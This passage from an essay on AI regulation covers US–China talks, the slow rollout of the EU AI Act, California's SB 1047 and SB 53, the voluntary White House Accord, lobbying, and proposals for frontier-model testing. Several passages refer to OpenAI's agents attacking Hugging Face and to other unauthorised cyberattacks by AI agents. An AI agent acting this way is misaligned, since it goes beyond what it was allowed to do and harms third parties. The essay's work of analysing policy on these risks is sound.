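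These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. In this example, someone who considers a Chinese victory nearly as bad as extinction should race. But if slowing down reduced the American chance of being first only to 85%, it would be better even for someone who puts *v* at zero (0.72 against 0.68). So it matters how much of the lead a slowdown would give up. The example also assumes that slowing down reduces the danger whoever wins. If China were more careless, American restraint would achieve less.

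Racing might also cause a war. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments in a hurry would let AI make more military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones. Inspectors can count missiles but can't measure how capable an AI is, so each side could overestimate its own strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might strike first. They admit there are reasons to doubt this, since most politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But a race becomes more dangerous as the third premise becomes more convincing, because a country has most reason to attack if it believes that coming second means permanent defeat.

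### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to talk about these risks. They held a first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

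Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

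The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did, because no report that the governments had held or cancelled it seems to have appeared by 2 December.

Nothing on the agenda Bessent described would limit how fast either country develops AI. Compliance with a limit would also be hard to verify. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China can't accept outside inspection of its models' weights and training, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis.

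In an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would not slow research, but it would be easier to agree on because each government could apply the same tests to its own companies without letting in the other's inspectors.

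## Why does law move more slowly than AI?

Even if governments agreed on what developers must do before releasing a model, they would still have to pass a law, write technical standards and hire people to check compliance. Each step takes time even when nobody obstructs it, and lobbying and vetoes can add to the delay. The European Union's AI Act has taken years despite broad support, including a vote of 523 to 46 in the European Parliament.

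### The AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The dates below come from the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The last column gives OpenAI's latest generation of models at the time.

| Date | Step | OpenAI's latest generation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | GPT-3.5 |
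| June 2023 | The Parliament agrees its position | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | GPT-4, with GPT-5 five days later |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5, with GPT-6 a month later |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally August 2026) | |
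| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | |

OpenAI released three generations of models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, between the proposal of the EU AI Act and the day the Commission could first enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. This count is a crude measure of progress because companies choose their own version numbers. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 16-fold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed the duties on AI used in hiring and credit scoring.

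The 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. A company whose software screened job applicants would have had to meet strict requirements, while the maker of a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model can do both jobs and thousands of others, so it had no obvious place in this scheme. The 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once, according to Reuters (2023).

ChatGPT came out while the European Parliament was still working on its version of the AI Act. The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard institute that studies the internet, considered this fortunate because lawmakers could still add rules for general-purpose models.

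Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes the idea that ChatGPT took lawmakers by surprise. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, and others had pointed out the gap on general-purpose models in August 2021, and by that November governments were discussing separate treatment for them. Uuk helped shape the final rules and has a reason to defend them, but the dates support him. National governments agreed provisions on general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon to be responding to it, but the Parliament's stricter, tiered rules for these models came afterwards.

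A faster process might have produced a worse law. If the EU had finished the AI Act in early 2022, the Act would have had few or no rules for general-purpose models. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) think the Act could then have been largely ineffective for these models.

The EU AI Act took 39 months to pass and will take another 48 to take full effect. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. About three weeks before that year ended, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Commission can now demand documents and access to models, run its own evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1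 billion.

The high-risk duties are late partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready, and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce them, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission proposed postponing the duties in November 2025. The postponement took effect eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

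### Too early to know, too late to change

Faster procedures would not remove the problem Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), that a technology is easy to control only while its harms are still unknown. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A law based on that view would have improved road surfaces but done nothing about exhaust fumes.

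Amodei reports a similar experience with Anthropic's own safety framework. In a footnote to the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that if a company sets fixed requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% (a rhetorical figure) of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. But a company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law.

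Established technologies are hard to change, though this is truer of some AI models than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it quickly, unlike a carmaker whose cars are already on the road. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, and businesses that have reorganised their work around a model will object to losing it.

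Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in 2011 that law lags behind technology because laws tend to assume that technology will stay as it was when they were written, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at adjusting to change. In a later paper with the ethicist Wendell Wallach, which Reuel and Undheim quote, he wrote that regulators "fail to put in place appropriately tailored regulatory measures" by the time new uses of a fast-moving technology begin to affect society. Even laws passed quickly would go out of date unless somebody could revise them.

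### What regulators can find out

Regulators also need to know what a model can do, and the developer usually finds out first. Some outside testers still get only days with a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they can't finish large tests before the release.

Testing is also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws. These flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million.

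Congress gave the US institute that tests AI models $10 million when it started in 2024, so one such test would have used 10–20% of it. The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent $10 million on capital investment about every six minutes, and £100 million in under an hour and a half. The institutes' figures are from earlier years, and much of the companies' money pays for ordinary cloud computing, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

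Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the British institute had more than 150 staff by early 2025 and complained that the EU had only about 30 people implementing the AI Act. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reported that the EU's AI Office has since grown to over 140 people, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan puts the unit at 36. By either count, the unit has about one person for each of the 44 models that four American companies had released in 2026 by mid-November.

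The EU's AI safety unit and the unit that handles compliance expect about 40 new posts between them in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* But funded posts can remain vacant, and in 2025 the safety unit still had no permanent head, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

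Testers without legal powers also depend on the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." The Commission's new right to demand access should help. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another evaluation group, worries that a model could cause harm during training or internal tests, before any outsider has seen it. The new right helps less with that danger.

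Even full access would not tell regulators everything they need to know. They can learn what a company knows by hiring experts and demanding documents, but even Anthropic can't yet specify which tests would show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

### Acting early or waiting

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

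Whether a government should wait for better evidence before legislating depends on how long the wait will be and whether an early law would prevent a better one. Suppose a bill that is ready now would prevent 30% of the harm from AI, and a later bill based on better evidence would prevent 70%. If AI threatens the same amount of harm every year, the first bill prevents 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 years' worth of harm over five years. The better bill, if it takes effect after *t* years, prevents 0.7(5 − *t*) years' worth over the same period. If passing the first bill rules out the better one, waiting is worthwhile only when *t* is below about 2.9 years.

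These percentages are invented, but the wait has to include the time it takes to pass the better law, and the AI Act took 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the government in this example should pass the weak bill now, even though it could not replace it for five years. If it can replace the bill later, the case for acting now is even stronger, because the only drawback is having to comply with a poor rule in the meantime.

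This calculation would change if the rule turned out to be harmful. It would also change if the danger grew every year, because most of the harm would then come after the better law had arrived. But waiting looks much worse if one of the early harms could be a catastrophe.

### Amodei's case for acting now

Amodei's June essay describes this dilemma from a developer's perspective, comparing governments to Treebeard, a giant tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

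According to Amodei, Anthropic expected in 2023 and 2024 that AI might escape human control or help people make biological weapons, but didn't know exactly how these risks would appear or how to test for them. It concluded that laws should make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Governments could then use that evidence to write more precise rules.

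Amodei thinks the evidence has now arrived, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He proposes a system like the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Independent testers would check every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He fears that governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology.

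Amodei is probably right that a detailed 2023 law would have named some of the wrong tests, but lawmakers didn't need to name any. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that he had mixed feelings about, would have required developers of the largest models to protect their weights, report safety incidents and hire outside auditors. All three are close to measures he now supports. His own proposal also leaves the choice of tests to evaluators, which a law could have done two years earlier.

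### Rules that follow disasters

Governments often wait for a disaster, rather than evidence, before they act. Chatham House cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety rules and obligations to share information, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter capital requirements for banks. After Chernobyl's reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took only until September to adopt conventions on warning and helping each other after nuclear accidents. The main American banking reform took longer, becoming law in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

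Experts had understood both risks beforehand, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain why the rules came late. Chatham House thinks a crisis helps because it shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one party to block them. It also warns that crises reliably produce rules, but not necessarily good ones. Their quality depends on what officials and experts had prepared.

The attack on Hugging Face was a much smaller shock than Chernobyl, and so far the American government has responded with a voluntary accord. The European Commission could act under existing law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Whether the Commission orders changes or imposes fines will be an early test of its powers.

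Learning from disasters works only if people survive them and can tell what went wrong. It is a poor method for the worst outcomes AI developers warn about, such as losing control of a system that can resist correction.

### When governments have moved quickly

Some governments have regulated much faster than the AI Act's history would suggest.

| Rule | Time from proposal or trigger | What made it quick |
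|---|---|---|
| EU COVID certificate, 2021 | 3.5 months from proposal to use | An emergency, and countries that wanted travel to resume |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | 4 months from ChatGPT's release | An existing data protection law |
| China's rules on generative AI, 2023 | 4 months from draft to effect, 8.5 from ChatGPT's release | Regulators could act without a new law |
| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, 2026 | About a year after the Commission proposed the law that contains it | A narrow ban in a law that was already under way |

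The Commission proposed the COVID certificate in March 2021, five weeks before it proposed the AI Act, and travellers were using it by July. Both proposals went through the same institutions, so the EU's lawmaking process alone does not explain why the AI Act took longer. However, the certificate was a much simpler measure, and governments could see the damage from delay every day.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, made changes, and restored the service four weeks later. The authority could act quickly because it was applying a general law that the EU had passed years before ChatGPT existed.

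China's regulators issued their generative AI rules under existing cybersecurity and data laws, and they already had experience registering algorithms. They also narrowed the rules between the draft and the final version. The newest case is the EU's ban on "nudification" apps and similar systems, which took effect on 2 December 2026 with fines of up to 7% of a company's turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

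These cases suggest that law need not trail technology by years. Governments move fast when a regulator already has the power to act, or when the rule is narrow and the harm is obvious. But a limit on how fast companies develop frontier models would need new powers in most countries, affect an entire industry, and address harms that have mostly not happened yet.

### Rules designed to change

Lawmakers could shorten the lag by passing a general law early, with binding minimum standards based on current knowledge, and letting regulators improve the standards as they learn more. Reuel and Undheim call this adaptive governance, an idea they take from environmental management.

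Critics object to the AI Act's presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Better algorithms could let companies build equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the operations and escape the stricter duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk.

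Article 51 of the Act's final text lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, contrary to Reuel and Undheim's claim that the Act has no provision for updating it. The delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or national governments object. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which nearly a thousand people and organisations helped to draft. Uuk values it because officials can update it without reopening the law. The drawback of this flexibility is that companies don't have to sign the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

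Adaptive rules depend on the same scarce staff as testing does, because a regulator can only update rules if it notices that they are out of date. Adaptive rules also give companies less certainty about what the law will require and more chances to influence the regulator in private. Reuel and Undheim list these last two problems among the weaknesses of their approach.

American rules for combining the DNA of different organisms are an early example of rules that adapted, and no disaster prompted them. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some of these experiments because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to discuss precautions, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines in June 1976. The NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards, as experiments went ahead without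 the feared accidents.

The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money. No government agency can enforce rules on frontier developers this way, because they get their money from investors and customers.

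## How much of the government's slowness is a political choice?

In 2024, California's legislature passed a safety bill for frontier developers in less than seven months, while the EU took 39 months to pass its AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill that September. Slow procedure can't explain the veto. American politicians have also repealed an existing binding rule and settled for voluntary promises in its place, and some of their reasons were good.

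### What California kept

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

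Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 can't have been decisive, because exactly a year after vetoing it he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. The two bills differed more in what they required of developers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
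| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Yes | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

SB 53 mostly kept the disclosure requirements and dropped the safety requirements. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, but they write it themselves. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate document, so the one with legal force need not be the one that guides the company.

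SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, revived outside checking in a milder form. Under the version he introduced in 2025, state-approved private organisations would have certified models, and developers who volunteered for certification would have gained some protection from lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The changes she negotiated brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

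Without the veto, the audits in SB 1047 would have started about six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An auditor might well have missed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment. But by September 2026 the companies were promising the White House that they would hire outside auditors, so the veto delayed a practice they later accepted.

### Attempts to stop the states

Republicans in Congress have tried to stop states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House approved a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that part by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in the autumn, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order doesn't cancel any state law, so companies still have to comply with each one unless a court blocks it.

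There is a reasonable argument for federal preemption, in which a single national rule overrides state laws. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that discriminates against job applicants, and an employer that hires nationally has to follow that rule along with every other state's. California's laws also affect many people who can't vote in the state, because most American frontier developers are based there. But the 2025 moratorium would have removed the state laws without putting a national rule in their place.

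In October 2023 President Biden issued a binding order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that set up reviews of frontier models before release, but companies can choose whether to take part, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the new order.

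### What the companies promised the White House

The White House Accord is the administration's main response to the cyberattacks of last summer. It is one page long and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company that signed agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems;
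2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. Two companies could therefore both report success even though their auditors tested for different things. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, the company's own board committee decides whether it has done enough about it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a company would risk little more than moral criticism by ignoring it. Microsoft, which also builds its own models, did not sign, though its chief executive attended the meeting.

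The companies that signed the accord will meet regularly to write standards, and the accord raises the possibility of putting its measures into law later. This lets the largest developers write the first draft of any future rules.

### Congress in the autumn of 2026

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI by October, and that about half of them aimed to reduce its harms. None of them has become a law that limits how companies develop frontier models.

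*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes how far apart lawmakers' positions were even after Amodei's September essay. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wanted companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit instead.

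Johnson's caution is a more convincing reason to reject the ban than to reject the Thune–Klobuchar plan. Congress can require companies to report what they find before it knows the solution, and the reports would help it look for one.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that if the companies think the frontier is moving too fast, they should slow down themselves and don't need Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Their delays since then show that he was partly right. But his advice works only when a company loses little by holding back. A company that slows down while its rival races gets its worst outcome, which is the reason to want a common rule.

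### China and the stock market

Trump gives competition with China as his main reason, and so does Bessent. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead "nothing else matters". This argument has little bearing on rules that barely affect speed. For example, having to report incidents within 72 hours wouldn't make an American company fall behind Alibaba.

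AP adds that Trump sees AI as an engine for the stock market. The economy's dependence on AI gives any president a reason to be careful about regulating it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital investments this year equal to more than 2% of the American economy, although they spend some of the money abroad. A rule that made investors doubt those plans would hurt pension savers and construction workers within months, while any accident it prevented would not appear in statistics.

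It is hard to tell how much this matters to Trump's decisions, since he also says he thinks the dangers won't happen. A president who cared about the market and took the warnings seriously would have a motive to regulate, because an AI disaster would also make share prices fall.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, by POGO's count. The companies' own filings give lower totals of $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that the companies use different legal definitions of lobbying, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta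 spent $5.9 million, more than any other big technology company.

These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's was about 0.01% of its revenue for the quarter. Also, not all the lobbying opposed regulation. OpenAI's filing lists safety oversight, as well as antitrust protection for competitors who share information. Competitors might need that protection to slow down together.

The industry has put far more into elections. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Two networks spent most heavily on AI policy:

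| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending and results. They contradict a common complaint that all the money is on the side of no regulation, which the campaigner Brendan Steinhauser made to POGO. In this election the side that wanted more regulation spent more, and much of its money also came from the AI industry.

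Leading the Future's higher success rate proves little, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. The group spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million for him, so money alone can't explain why he lost. The spending may still have had an effect that election results wouldn't show. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, thinks the aim was to frighten legislators away from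 the subject of AI.

### Asking for rules and fighting them

Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations "to do the very opposite". His example is OpenAI, which he says tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments haven't yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that his preferred policy on such reports "is to have one" and that not having one is the big issue.

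An incident policy doesn't address the accusation about audits. OpenAI has long said that it prefers national rules, and a company can want a federal law and still oppose a state audit. But when Congress is deadlocked, opposing a state law in favour of a federal one means having neither for now.

Brockman's record is also mixed. He gave money to Leading the Future, but in September he backed out of a further $25 million donation, according to the New York Times. At the end of that month he signed the accord for OpenAI, and in November he and Altman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. He may have changed his mind. Leading the Future says it wants national rules that protect workers and families without holding back innovation.

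Anthropic faces the opposite accusation, that it sincerely wants rules because they would hurt its competitors. It opposed the 2025 moratorium and spent money to elect candidates who would regulate the company, which is at least consistent with its public statements.

### The case for waiting

People who oppose early regulation can argue that the dangers are uncertain. In May 2025 Sacks accepted that mass unemployment and losing control of superintelligence were legitimate worries, but said companies were exaggerating them beyond what the evidence supported. Unauthorised attacks by AI agents have since weakened that argument about cyber risks, but it remains stronger about extinction, for which the evidence is still indirect.

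Bad rules also do harm. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI in hiring, lending and other important decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. By then, companies had spent a year preparing for duties that the state was already planning to rewrite.

Sacks calls federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). He expects queues to slow American companies so much that China wins. Queues are a real danger, but their length would depend on staffing. If one team of testers needed three weeks for each model, it could check about 17 a year, fewer than the 44 that four companies had released by mid-November. Three teams could keep up, even if every small model needed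 a test.

Developers who publish their weights have a special reason to worry, because they can't shut down copies on other people's computers. A law that made them responsible for what strangers do with their models might stop them from publishing at all. Researchers and small companies would then lose models that they can study and adapt cheaply, and would depend more on a few large suppliers. Wiener amended SB 1047 so that the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, but many open-source developers still opposed it.

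These are good arguments against detailed rules about how to build AI. They are much weaker against incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits, which cost a frontier developer little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. Legislators also refused or delayed several of those measures.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes federal legislation with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

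1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would test frontier models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
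4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example by making companies wait before using a much more capable model to build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first three resemble a stricter version of the accord with legal force. The last two are the common rule needed in the formal models, though Amodei leaves the fifth vague. He also wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm even if they obeyed it. In June his company, Anthropic, proposed that a federal law override state laws on the specific safety functions it covered, so the company has moved towards favouring more state authority.

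*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that regulating companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" lets those incumbents write the rules and shut out everyone behind them. He adds that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker).

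The objection about incumbents applies to some of the principles more than others. Argil and most start-ups don't train frontier models, so the duties wouldn't apply to them. A newcomer that does train one needs billions of dollars for chips, so the cost of compliance is small by comparison. The waiting period would hold back the leaders most, since a company that is behind could use its new models straight away. But an industry-wide speed limit could protect today's leaders by preventing a newcomer from overtaking them. The objection applies more to the accord than to Amodei's plan, because the accord lets the companies write the standards.

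Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused some military uses. If the government could block models, it might use that power to punish a company in a similar dispute. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions. Courts could enforce such a process, but perhaps too slowly to save a product launch.

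Critics on the other side consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that Casar answered that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, had already objected to Amodei's September plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial races make the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning this one and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Mowshowitz likes most of the principles but doubts that required risk reports would affect a company determined to game them.

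### What voters want and what can pass

In September, 64% of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing "too fast". In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. In November's exit poll for NBC, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Politicians can ignore what a majority wants on AI if those people vote on other issues. Exit polls found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, but the question combined fear of AI with anger about construction and electricity bills. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours a slowdown, guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the voters' backlash.

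By his count the Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. If they all vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that can block most bills. That looks within reach, because Hawley and some other Republicans already want action on AI. But overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives would have to vote against their own president. That is about a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate and more than a fifth of those in the House.

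Steven Cohen, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes. But Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate (Stanton). Democrats don't yet agree on whether federal rules should override state laws.

Wiblin thinks Congress may already have veto-proof majorities for better protection of model weights and tighter export controls, and perhaps for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. Congress could also attach measures, such as more money for the federal institute that tests AI models, to bills that a president finds hard to refuse. The annual defence bill is the usual choice, though Trump vetoed it in 2020 and Congress overrode him. Committees can make company staff testify under oath about unpublished safety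 tests without passing any law, so a president can't veto this.

None of these would slow the companies down. Wiblin expects that a binding limit on speed will require another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, and he wants people to draft the law before then.

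## What does the history of climate policy explain about AI?

Emissions have kept rising through decades of climate warnings, and people who write about AI often expect it to follow the same pattern. Political scientists still disagree about why climate policy was slow. Some say countries waited for each other to act, while others blame conflict within countries between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. If the first explanation also applies to AI, there may be a race that only a common rule can stop. If the second applies, companies and investors may be blocking rules that a country could adopt alone.

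### Emissions since the first report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, published its first report in 1990. The panel was certain that human emissions were adding to the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and it calculated that keeping carbon dioxide (CO2) at its 1990 level would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%.

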